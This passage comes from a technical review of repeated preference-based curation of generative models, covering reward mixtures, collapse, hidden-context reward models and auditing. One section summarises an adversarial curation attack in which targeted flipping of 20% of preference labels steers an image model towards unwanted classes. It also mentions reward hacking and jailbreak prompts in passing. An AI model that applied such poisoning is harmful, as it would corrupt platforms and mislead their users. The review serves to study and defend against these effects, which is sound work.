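(q − κ₁)/(1 − κ₁) ≤ a ≤ q/(1 − κ₂),

with any bound below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1. As the gaps grow, both leakage factors approach zero and a approaches q. If q lies between κ₁ and 1 − κ₂, neither basin can disappear. The proof covers loops that never settle, because it shows that the share eventually stays near or inside the same range. For more than two rewards, each basin's share similarly approaches its reward's sampling weight as leakage vanishes.

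Both basins remain, so the rewards still vary across the model's outputs. In the limit, the variance of reward i is at least a(1 − a)(Δᵢ − 2ε)². For an equal mix of A and B, r₁ is 3 half the time and 0 half the time, so its variance is 2.25. Repeated selection with r₁ alone would reduce this variance to zero.

These results are about variety between basins. Within a basin, repeated selection can still narrow the outputs to the few that score highest. The relative proportions of a basin's outputs stay fixed only if they all have the same score under each reward.

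### Solving for the shares

That special case also has an exact solution, which shows how leakage works. Suppose both leakage factors equal κ, and nothing remains outside the basins. If a is the first basin's current share, its next share is

a_new = q · a/[a + κ(1 − a)] + (1 − q) · κa/[κa + (1 − a)].

The first term covers selections by r₁ and the second covers selections by r₂. The share stops changing at 0, at 1, or at

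a = [q − κ(1 − q)] / (1 − κ).

The table applies this to κ = 0.1, which corresponds to a gap of 2.3 points between the basins under each reward.

| Sampling weight q of r₁ | Lower bound | First basin's final share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

Leakage increases the majority's share of the outputs. A group with 30% of the selections ends up with 26% of the outputs, and one with 10% ends up with 1%. If the majority's weight exceeds 1/(1 + κ), or about 0.91 here, the smaller basin disappears.

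The threshold depends on whether the smaller basin grows when it is very rare. Nearly all competing outputs are then in the first basin, so selection by r₂ multiplies the smaller basin's share by about 10, and selection by r₁ multiplies it by about 0.1. On average, its share is multiplied by 10(1 − q) + 0.1q. This is 3.07 at q = 0.7, so the basin recovers quickly, and 0.60 at q = 0.95, so it dies out. With a single reward, rare outputs get no such boost.

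### Why the pool size matters

A multiplier of 10 requires at least 10 candidates, since a pool of K candidates allows a multiplier of at most K. Falahati and colleagues show that, within the basins, the gap between finite and infinite pools shrinks at least as fast as √(log K / K), so their conclusions hold approximately for large K. For small K, the same selection rule can produce a very different outcome. The next table shows results calculated from the exact finite-pool update, again with κ = 0.1.

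| Candidates per selection | Share of selections a minority needs to survive | Final share of a minority with 30% of selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 29.6% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 17.3% | 0.22 |
| Large-pool limit | 9.1% | 0.26 |

When each selection is between two candidates, any majority eventually takes over. If the candidates come from different basins, the majority's candidate wins more than half the time, however rare the minority's outputs have become. In larger pools, a rare output competes with several common outputs that r₂ scores low, so it gains more from selections made using r₂.

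Even without leakage, the outputs a minority prefers can disappear. While they are rare, their share multiplies by about K(1 − q) per round, where K is the number of candidates and 1 − q is the minority's share of selections. They therefore survive only if the minority makes more than 1/K of the selections, or 25% with four candidates, as on Midjourney. If the minority made 30% of the selections, its preferred outputs would survive but end up as only about 12% of all outputs.

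### When a compromise takes over

The table shows C's share over several rounds in the original example, with q = 0.5 and a large pool.

| Rounds | C when drawing a reward per selection | C when averaging the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Repeated draws end with half A and half B, while repeated averaging ends with only C, because C's average score is 2 and A and B each average 1.5. After t rounds of averaging, C is exp(0.5t) times as likely as either A or B.

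However, drawing doesn't always eliminate the compromise, C. Once A and B each have a share of one half, Z₁ and Z₂ both equal (e³ + 1)/2 ≈ 10.5. If C scores s under both rewards, each round multiplies its probability by about exp(s)/10.5 while it is rare. For s = 2, this factor is 0.70, so C dies out. When s is above about 2.36, the factor exceeds 1 and C takes over completely. Averaging favours C whenever s is above 1.5, so the two procedures lead to opposite results when s is between 1.5 and about 2.36, and to the same result when s is higher.

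The threshold also depends on how strict the selection is. If the developer divides the scores by β before the Bradley–Terry choice, the threshold is 1.77 for β = 4 and 2.83 for the stricter β = 0.25. Strict selection favours each group's first choice, so a compromise has to score almost as high. Pool size also matters. With pools of two, C beats each of A and B 57% of the time on average, so it takes over even with its original score of 2.

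The theorem excludes such a takeover by assuming that everything outside the two basins loses probability in every round. Falahati and colleagues acknowledge that a compromise can break this assumption, and recommend treating the compromise as an additional basin. This is consistent, but it makes the theorem hard to use for prediction, because a developer would need to know in advance which outputs will gain probability, and that depends on Z₁ and Z₂ in future rounds. The claim that several rewards prevent collapse therefore holds only when no compromise is good enough to take over. If one is, the model can end up giving a single kind of answer that both groups like.

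### Tests on points in a plane

The simplest experiments by Falahati and colleagues replace text with points in a plane. The two rewards are the negative squared distances to centres at (2, 2) and (8, 8). The model starts as a normal distribution around the midpoint. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers generate 100 candidates, make 500 selections from them and refit the model.

With q = 0.5, the final model produced points around both centres, and the variance of both rewards stayed well above zero. With only one reward, the model collapsed to a small region and the variance fell sharply. Across different values of q, the share of points at each centre stayed close to the sampling weights.

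The two clusters came partly from the model's form, because the researchers chose the number of clusters in advance. They fitted a single normal distribution for the first ten rounds and a mixture of two after that. The experiment shows that a model able to represent two clusters keeps both under drawn rewards.

When the distance d between the centres was reduced to about 2, the two clusters merged into a compromise. The update formula predicts a transition in this region. If all other outputs are at the midpoint, an output a small distance z towards one centre has a multiplier of exp(−z²) · cosh(zd). For small z, this exceeds 1 only if d is greater than √2 ≈ 1.4, assuming β = 1. The midpoint is a stable compromise below that distance, and just above it the clusters should still be too close together to distinguish easily.

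A separate simulation applied the large-pool formula directly and compared the final shares with the leakage bounds. For q = 0.9 and centres 2 units apart, the first basin's share was 0.910, within the bounds of 0.898 and 0.918. The other shares were also within their bounds and close to q. However, the results table has the same figures for distances of 2 and 4, although leakage should be much lower at 4.

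The paper also gives conflicting figures for how fast outputs outside the basins disappear. The text gives a fall in the logarithm of their total probability of about 1.3 per round when the centres are 2 units apart and 13.6 when they are 8 apart, while the table gives 0.57 and 0.59. The text's figures would mean that the greater distance speeds up the decay about tenfold, and the table's that it makes almost no difference. Both sets are consistent with the theorem that the decay is exponential, but neither is a reliable estimate of its speed.

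### Tests on images and text

On CIFAR-10, Falahati and colleagues used a classifier's probability for a chosen class as each reward. In each of 25 rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500, and retrained the image generator. The table shows the results when every reward had an equal chance of being used for a selection. FID measures how far the generated images are from real ones, and lower is better. Entropy measures how evenly the images cover the ten classes, with a maximum of 2.30.

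| Number of rewards | FID | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.69 |

More rewards gave better results on both measures, but the design makes this likely. Each extra reward favors another class of image, so a model trained with five rewards should cover more classes than one trained with a single reward. Covering more classes also improves FID, because the real images used for comparison include all ten.

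The runs with unequal weights are a harder test of the theory, and they don't match its simplest version. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the entropy would be 0.61 if setting q to 0.3 gave the first class 30% of the images. The measured entropy was 0.04, which means that one class had taken over almost completely. The entropy was 0.11 at weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.79 at 0.4 and 0.6. Either high leakage or a small candidate pool could eliminate a minority with 30% of the selections. Errors in retraining, which the theory leaves out, could also contribute.

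Another experiment used three learned reward models instead of class-based rewards. PickScore and ImageReward predict which image people would prefer for a given description, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rates beauty. FID ended at about 60 to 72 with one reward, 52 to 58 with two and 44 with all three. This is better evidence that mixing rewards preserves quality and variety, since none of the three is tied to a particular class. The variance of a reward usually stayed high only if that reward was used in the selections. When the researchers left out the aesthetic predictor, for example, its scores became almost as uniform as in the single-reward runs.

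For text, the researchers trained a small, six-layer GPT-2-style model on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They used two rewards with different target lengths, each subtracting one point for every word above or below its target. In each of 20 rounds, they selected 200 texts, weighting the two rewards equally, then retrained the model and added newly selected texts to the pool. Text lengths remained more varied when the targets were further apart.

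This experiment can't show that drawing the reward caused the wide range of lengths. Suppose the targets are 20 and 60 words. A 30-word text loses 10 points under the first reward and 30 under the second, and a 40-word text loses 20 under each. Both lose 20 on average, as does every other length between the targets. Averaging the rewards would therefore also leave a wide range of lengths that grows with the distance between the targets. Rewards that penalised squared distance would make a better test, because their average has a single peak halfway between the targets.

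The experiment closest to alignment training used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 responses to prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the researchers retrained it on a selection of them. A learned reward model scored helpfulness, and a safety classifier estimated the probability that a response was safe. Selecting only for helpfulness made the responses less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Choosing between the two rewards at random, with equal probability, kept both scores competitive.

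Drawing the rewards also reduced repetition and slowed the loss of general language ability. About 60% of the word pairs in the responses were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% with either reward alone. Perplexity on held-out text, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary writing, rose by about 6 points instead of 8 or 9.

The Qwen experiment is stronger evidence for using both rewards than for the two-basin theorem. One response can be both helpful and safe, so the basins may overlap, and a model that did well on both rewards might be producing compromise responses. An averaged reward might have worked equally well. The language models are also small by current standards, and 30 rounds on 500 responses each is a small training run, so the size of the effect in a large chatbot is unknown.

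### Two curators in sequence

Sometimes two groups select outputs one after the other. A company chooses what its model learns from, and users then decide which of the model's outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, study a loop in which an owner selects training data, the model retrains, and the public selects from its outputs. The public's choices then join the data for the next round. The paper describes three long-run outcomes, depending on which outputs each side scores highest:

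- **Same favourites.** Only the shared favourites survive, and everything else disappears exponentially fast. The paper calls this the consensus trap.
- **Some shared favourites.** Only the outputs that are favourites of both sides survive. If the owner likes answers of 2 to 4 words and the public likes 4 to 6, only four-word answers remain.
- **No shared favourites.** The owner's favourites survive, and among those the model converges to the ones the public likes best.

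For large pools, the first two outcomes follow from how selection changes an output's probability. Selection by the owner multiplies it by exp(r_O), and selection by the public multiplies it by exp(r_P). A full cycle multiplies it by exp(r_O + r_P), so the loop favours outputs with the highest sum of the two rewards. An output with the top score on both rewards also has the highest sum.

The third outcome doesn't follow from this calculation. If the public's selections supply the next round's candidates, it makes no difference who selects first. With r₁ as the owner's reward and r₂ as the public's, A and B have sums of 3 and C has a sum of 4, so C would take over, whereas the theorem predicts A. The owner's advantage seems to depend on a simplification in the paper, which sets each new model equal to the owner's selection and leaves out the public's. In practice, the advantage would then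 depend on how much of the public's selection goes back into training.

The experiments are inconclusive. In a simulation with points in a plane, the results after 100 rounds matched all three descriptions. In a text experiment with GPT-2, where the owner and the public shared no favourites, the model's outputs settled at about four words. The set-up section says the owner prefers 1 to 3 words and the public 5 to 6, but the caption to the results gives 3 to 4 for the owner. If the caption is right, four words is the owner's favourite length closest to the public's, as the theorem predicts, but if the set-up section is right, four words is outside both ranges and looks like a compromise.

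### Individual differences around one reward

Users can also differ without belonging to distinct groups. Zhao and colleagues model people who share a reward r but whose judgements vary around it. Each candidate in a pool receives its own random adjustment ε(x), and the choice depends on exp(r(x) + ε(x)). In a large pool, selection then acts as if there were a single score,

Q(x) = exp(r(x)) · E[exp(ε(x))].

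Without real data, the loop still collapses to the outputs with the highest Q. If the adjustments have the same distribution for every output, these are the outputs with the highest r. If people disagree more about some outputs, those outputs gain an advantage, as uncertain answers do under the optimistic reward r_high.

Varied preferences alone therefore do not prevent collapse. In the two-reward loop, one reward governs the whole pool, so r₂ always determines its share of the selections. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, each candidate is adjusted independently, and the differences average out into one score per output.

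In the laptop example, suppose the procedure uses r₁ with probability 0.51. If it draws a reward model once for each pool, repeated selection from large pools ends with about 51% A and 49% B. If it draws one separately for each candidate, Q is 10.73 for A, 10.35 for B and about 7.39 for C. The ratio of A to B then grows by 3.7% in every round, so A's share reaches 97% after 100 rounds and eventually approaches 100%.

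### Hostile selections

One of the rewards might represent people who want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits users to make bad selections on a competitor's platform. A fraction φ of the selections follow a hostile reward h, and the rest follow the ordinary users' reward r. This is the two-reward procedure with q = 1 − φ.

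Whether the ordinary users still benefit depends on the covariance between exp(r) and exp(h) over the model's outputs. If it is positive, the hostile selections usually favour outputs that ordinary users also like, and the average of exp(r) continues to rise. If it is negative, Wei and Zhang can no longer guarantee an improvement. For a large pool, their update formula gives the exact change in one round:

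(1 − φ) · Var(exp(r)) / E[exp(r)] + φ · Cov(exp(r), exp(h)) / E[exp(h)].

The first term can outweigh a negative covariance. If r₁ is the users' reward, r₂ is the hostile users' reward, and there are equal numbers of A, B and C, the variance is 62.9 and the covariance is −58.5. The average of exp(r₁) then rises in the first round unless hostile users control more than about 52% of the selections.

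A smaller hostile group can still have a lasting effect. With κ = 0.1 and a large pool, a group that controls 20% of the selections ends up with 13% of the outputs. The boost that keeps a minority's preferred answers in the model also keeps a hostile group's, because the selection rule does not distinguish between the two.

Wei and Zhang tested a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, using a reward that ranked the ten classes from most to least preferred. Ordinary selection moved the model towards the preferred classes. They then changed 20% of the preference labels, choosing the ones likely to do the most harm, and the model ended up producing mostly the three least-preferred classes. Changing the same number of labels at random did less damage, and its effect varied from run to run. The targeted attack had more influence than the two-basin formula would predict for 20% of the selections, probably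 because a reward model learned from the changed labels and could apply the error to many images.

Adding real images limited the damage but didn't restore what users wanted, because it moved the classes back towards the equal proportions in the real data, while users preferred some classes to others. Wei and Zhang also warn against simply filtering out unusual selections, because this could remove the genuine preferences of a minority.

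## Estimating the hidden mix of rewards and its effects

The calculations so far assumed that the rewards and their weights are known, but developers often know neither. Preference datasets usually pool many people's judgements without recording which group each person belongs to or which quality they were judging. The effect on the trained model is also uncertain, because errors in the rewards, small candidate pools and imperfect retraining can all make its outputs differ from what the formulas predict.

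### What one reward model learns from pooled judgements

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge was following. The paper proves that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to judgements affected by hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

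The Borda count depends mostly on how many people prefer an answer and much less on how strongly. The paper's example is a chatbot for college applicants that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but judges who follow the Bradley–Terry rule prefer the answer that mentions it only 42% of the time. Training the chatbot with a reward model based on their choices therefore leads it to omit the grant.

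In the laptop example with two equal groups, the medium-length answer (C) beats the short one (A) in 27% of the first group's comparisons and 88% of the second group's, or 57% overall. C also beats the long answer (B) in 57% of comparisons overall, and A and B tie. A single reward model fitted to the pooled data therefore puts C ahead by log(0.575/0.425) ≈ 0.30, while the average of the two groups' rewards puts it ahead by 0.5. At β = 1, C would make up 40% of the outputs with the pooled model and 45% with the averaged rewards. Pooling the judgements is therefore far closer to averaging the rewards, which also favours the compromise, than to drawing one reward per selection.

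A single reward model can also rank answers in the wrong order. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one scoring three answers 6, 1 and 4 and the other scoring them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average. A single reward model ranks it above the first answer if the third makes up 2% of the alternatives in the dataset, but below the first if the third makes up 4%, even though everyone's preferences are the same in both datasets. The researchers also estimated each political group's rewards from its answers to 1,519 Pew survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

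Pooling is harmless to the ranking when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned order then matches the order of average values, under mild conditions on the noise. To detect the harmful case, they fit a distribution of values to each answer instead of one score. In one version, answer a has a mean μₐ and a standard deviation σₐ, and

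P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Unlike the spread of a reward ensemble, this spread doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulates if people really differ. The variance of the means, divided by that variance plus the average of the σ², gives an r² between 0 and 1. A low value suggests that hidden context explains much of the variation.

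They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, although the model never received labels separating the two. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training. One trained only on the harmlessness data did so on 4%. For another version of the method, scoring each answer near the bottom of its fitted distribution cut the rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

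Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of these distributions. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The multiplier cancels in r², but it changes an answer's variance in reward points. The paper's method sets the scale by learning how often an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If 84% of people value an answer above 0 and 50% value it above 2, the mean and standard deviation of its value are both 2.

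Even with the right variances, the fitted distributions describe each answer separately, so they can show that answers A and B both divide people, but not that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B.

### Fitting the groups and their shares

A mixture model represents the groups directly. Suppose there are M groups with shares q₁ to q_M, each with its own reward. A person belongs to one group throughout, so the probability of all of person i's choices is

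Lᵢ = q₁ · P₁(choices of i) + … + q_M · P_M(choices of i),

where P_k(choices of i) is the product of the Bradley–Terry probabilities of those choices under reward r_k. The developer looks for the shares and rewards that make the product of Lᵢ over all the people as large as possible.

This would be easy if the groups were known, since each reward model could train on its own group's data. Expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard statistical algorithm, gets around the missing labels by alternating between two steps:

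1. **Expectation.** With the current shares and rewards, compute the probability that person i belongs to group k, which is γᵢₖ = q_k · P_k(choices of i) / Lᵢ.
2. **Maximisation.** Set each share q_k to the average of γᵢₖ over all the people. Refit each reward r_k to everyone's judgements, giving those of person i a weight of γᵢₖ.

Suppose the current estimates are the two laptop rewards with equal shares. A person who picks A over C has an 86% chance of belonging to the first group. If they also pick A over B, the chance rises to 99%, and both judgements count almost entirely towards r₁ in the next fit.

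When the maximisation step finds the true optimum, no round of EM can lower the likelihood, but the algorithm can still settle on a poor solution. If all the reward models start identical, every person is equally likely to belong to each group, so every model trains on the same data with the same weights and they all stay identical. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) therefore starts from a rough clustering of the data. Its version of EM skips the reward models and trains one language model per group with direct preference optimization.

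They tested it on simulated users who each answered 32 opinion-poll questions, in proportion to real responses from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Averaged over the four countries, the method's best model for each country predicted 73.5% of choices, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained on everyone and 74.0% for models trained with the true country labels. The countries evidently agreed on enough questions that knowing the groups made little difference to accuracy. EM did increase the average margin by which the models favoured the chosen answers.

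### A hidden variable for each person

People may not fall into a few distinct groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) represent each person by a hidden list of numbers, z, and train one reward model, r(y, z), that takes z as an extra input. People with similar tastes should end up with similar values of z.

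The likelihood of a choice is now its probability averaged over every possible z, which is impractical to compute for a neural network. Poddar and colleagues train a second network, the encoder, to read several of a person's judgements and return a normal distribution Q over that person's z. The two networks train together to maximise

E_Q[log P(choice | z)] − KL(Q ‖ prior).

The first term is high when values of z drawn from Q predict the person's choices well. The second term keeps Q close to a fixed prior distribution unless there is enough evidence in the judgements to move away from it. Raising the total raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the choice, which is hard to compute.

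To adapt to a new user, the system collects a few comparisons from them, runs the encoder on those comparisons and uses the resulting z. Poddar and colleagues report gains of 10–25% over earlier methods on language datasets with conflicting preferences. The method needs several judgements from each person and a record of which judgements came from the same person, but no demographic information. It doesn't estimate group shares, so a developer who wanted an estimate of q would have to cluster the inferred values of z.

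Comparisons also leave the scale of each person's reward poorly determined, and in these experiments different values of z produced rewards of very different sizes. Poddar and colleagues replace each score with the average probability that the person would prefer the output to the others. This is a Borda count for a single person, so it keeps that person's ranking while putting everyone's scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It also removes most of the information about how strong each preference is. For example, doubling every score in r₁ raises A's rescaled score against the other two answers only from 0.84 to 0.94.

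### What pairwise comparisons can't reveal

If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. If each person judges only one pair, no algorithm can tell these two populations apart, however many people take part. Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general version for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. If half the people have weights w and half have −w, one half prefers the first answer in a pair with probability σ(d) and the other half with probability σ(−d), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's under w. These probabilities add up to one, so the average is 0.5 for every pair and every w.

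This example depends on an exact balance, and other mixtures can be easier to recover. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, describes a proof that pairwise data determine a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models in nearly all cases if there are at least five items and people compare every pair. The threshold is five because with fewer items there are more unknowns than observed frequencies. With n items, two sets of scores and one share make 2(n − 1) + 1 unknowns, and the data supply n(n − 1)/2 frequencies. Four items give seven unknowns and six frequencies, while five items give nine unknowns and ten frequencies. The exceptions are special cases such as the mirror-image population. The result does not establish how much data a developer needs, and a population close to a special case could need an enormous amount.

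*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses simulated preference data to test whether the mixture model can recover the known mixtures that generated it. The model succeeded in most settings, but failed when there were many components with highly correlated scores or when noise dominated the data. Groups that agree on most things are therefore hard to separate, although confusing them also does less harm.

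Without information that links judgements to people or groups, no learning method can recover the ranking by average reward in every case either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for judges who always choose the answer they value more, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous choice rule, including Bradley–Terry.

### Asking more of each person

Asking each person for a second judgement distinguishes the mirror-image population from the indifferent one. Half of the people in the mirror-image population prefer both A to B and B to C, compared with a quarter in the indifferent population. The two populations still differ when the judgements are somewhat noisy. For example, if one group in the mirror-image population scores A, B and C as 2, 0 and −2, and the other scores them as −2, 0 and 2, the share with both preferences is 40%.

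Shirali and colleagues use such links to estimate how much people differ. They train a model on pairs of judgements by the same person to predict the probability J that a person would choose answer y₂ over y₁ on two independent occasions. If p is the overall probability of choosing y₂, then J − p² is the variance of that probability across people. Dividing by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap converts it to a variance in reward points. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because the model learns from judgements on different prompts. But the conversion treats the curve as a straight line, which works only for small differences. If two equal groups have gaps of +1 and −1, the estimated variance is 0.85, while the true variance is 1. For A and B in the laptop example, with gaps of +3 and −3, the estimate is 3.3 and the true variance is 9.

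Three-way choices can help estimate the mix of rewards even when each person makes only one choice. An indifferent population picks each of three answers a third of the time, while the mixed population with scores of 2, 0 and −2 picks A and C 44% of the time each and B only 12%. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a 2012 econometrics result that choices among three or more options determine the whole distribution of tastes. The result assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, that the answers a person sees don't depend on the person's tastes, and that the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails.

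Curation logs have this form when each pool contains at least three candidates, as on Midjourney. To use these logs, the developer must keep the rejected candidates as well as the selected ones.

To test three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user chose one of three short self-descriptions. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted the choices of users with that personality.

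| Method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True labels and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved the predictions for the two opposites, but most of the gap to the models with true labels remained. Identification guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data and a perfect fit. A three-way choice also carries more information than a two-way one, which could explain some of the gain by itself.

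If the developer can get a judgement from every group on the same pair, they can recover the average reward by keeping only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the first laptop group prefers C to A with odds of e⁻¹, and the second with odds of e². Given that they agree, the odds that both chose C are e⁻¹ · e² = e¹. Dividing the exponent by the number of groups gives 0.5, the average gap that the pooled reward model underestimated. This method discards most of the data, because the groups agree on only 32% of comparisons between A and C and 9% of those between A and B. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss function that trains the language model directly and reliably finds the optimum for the average reward must discard the disagreements. Fitting a separate reward model to each group and averaging the scores avoids discarding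 them.

### Measuring the trained model's outputs

Whatever the preference data reveal about the mix, the developer still has to check what training did with it. The following procedure extends the quantities that Falahati and colleagues record in each round:

1. Before training, fix a set of prompts and a margin ε for the basins. Collect the reward models, including some that training won't use.
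2. Draw many outputs per prompt from the base model and the trained model, with the same sampling settings.
3. Score every output with every reward model. Estimate the best possible score for each prompt from a large pool of outputs, and sort the outputs into those in the first basin, the second, both or neither.
4. Compute each reward's mean and variance within each prompt, then average over prompts.
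5. Compute the entropy of the categories, −Σ s log s, where s is each category's share.
6. During curation, record which reward governed each selection and which basin the survivor belongs to.

Computing variance within each prompt matters because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point for each prompt, which would inflate the variance if prompts were pooled. Pooling would also make a model look varied if it always gave short answers to half the prompts and long answers to the rest, even though a user sending any one prompt would only ever get one kind of answer.

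The "neither" category is easy to overlook. In their test with points in a plane, Falahati and colleagues assign every point to the nearer of the two reward centres, and for images they use the class a classifier predicts. Both shortcuts count a compromise output as belonging to one of the basins.

The table shows the measures for the laptop example after one round with β = 1 and a large pool. A is the first basin, B is the second, and C is in neither.

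| Procedure | First basin | Second basin | Neither | Mean of r₁ | Variance of r₁ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| r₁ alone | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.64 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.73 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| One reward drawn per selection | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.71 | 1.09 |

Entropy easily detects training on one reward but barely distinguishes averaging from drawing, because it doesn't depend on which categories are common. The basin shares and the variance differ clearly between the two.

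Rewards left out of training can help detect two problems. If one measures the same quality as a training reward and its mean falls while the training reward rises, the model is probably reward hacking. If it measures something else, such as humour, a shrinking variance can reveal a loss of variety that the training rewards miss. The variance of the aesthetic scores shrank in this way in the image experiments.

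Falahati and colleagues estimate leakage as the share of one reward's selections that fall in the other reward's basin. This share also depends on how common each basin is. If r₁ scores outputs 3 in basin A and 0 in basin B, and pools are large, 5% of r₁'s selections are leakage when the basins are equally common, but 31% are when B makes up 90% of the outputs. The ratio (s₂/b)/(s₁/a) corrects for this, where a and b are the shares of A and B before selection, and s₁ and s₂ are their shares among r₁'s selections. It is 0.05 in both cases. When scores are constant within each basin and pools are large, this ratio equals the leakage factor κ for that reward, so a developer can estimate κ from one round of selections before deciding whether to run more.

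### How many outputs to sample

A basin share is a proportion, so if n outputs are independent its standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a 95% margin of error m, the required number is

n = 1.96² · a(1 − a)/m².

With a = 0.5 and m = 0.03, this gives 1,068 outputs. Falahati and colleagues sample 1,000 points per round in their plane experiment, which gives a margin of about 3.1 percentage points. The 500 responses per round in their Qwen experiment would give a margin of 4.4 points.

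Comparing two models takes more outputs. At a leakage of κ = 0.1, a minority with 30% of the selections eventually accounts for 26% of the outputs. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level requires about 2,000 outputs from each model.

The first thing to check about a rare basin is whether the model still produces any outputs from it. A basin with a 1% share has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 outputs, while a basin with a 0.1% share requires about 3,000 for the same chance. Sample size matters in repeated curation because a basin too rare to appear in a small sample can still recover if enough selections use its reward.

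Outputs for the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. For n outputs in total, with m per prompt and a correlation of ρ between outputs for the same prompt, the effective sample size is n/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. With 50 prompts, 20 outputs each and ρ = 0.2, the 1,000 outputs carry as much information as about 208 independent ones, and the margin of error for a share near one half grows from 3.1 to 6.8 percentage points. Using more prompts with fewer outputs each reduces this loss but gives a poorer estimate of the variance within each prompt.

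Sampling more outputs doesn't correct classification errors. If the reward models put 5% of outputs on the wrong side of a basin's boundary, a basin with a true share of 1% appears to have 5.9%. People should therefore read some of the outputs classified as belonging to a rare basin. Sampling more outputs from one model also doesn't show how much the result varies with the random seed. To learn that, the developer has to repeat the training.

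### Inferring rewards from behaviour

An outside auditor may have a trained model and its base model but no reward models. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, apply a Bayesian version of this method to language models. They trained small models to avoid toxic text, using a classifier's score as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward from the outputs.

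For each prompt, they take one output y⁺ from the trained model and one output y⁻ from the base model. The inferred reward is a weighted sum θ · φ(y), where φ(y) is a list of features from a language model's internal representation of the text. The weights θ start with a normal prior centred on zero, and Bayes' rule gives

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · Π σ(α θ · [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]),

with one factor for each pair and a fixed scale α.

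The likelihood treats the trained model's output as the winner of a Bradley–Terry comparison. This is exact for a model that has reached the exponential tilt. Given two outputs, one from each model, the odds that y⁺ came from the trained model are π(y⁺)/π_base(y⁺) divided by π(y⁻)/π_base(y⁻). Under the tilt, these odds equal exp([r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]/β).

Many rewards can fit the same outputs. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the outputs, and the reward's scale can't be separated from β. The weights on features that change together are also hard to separate. If the trained model's outputs are always one unit more polite and one unit shorter than the base model's, the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 2 and 0 fit as well as 0 and 2, though the first reward favours politeness and the second brevity. A wide posterior should show this ambiguity.

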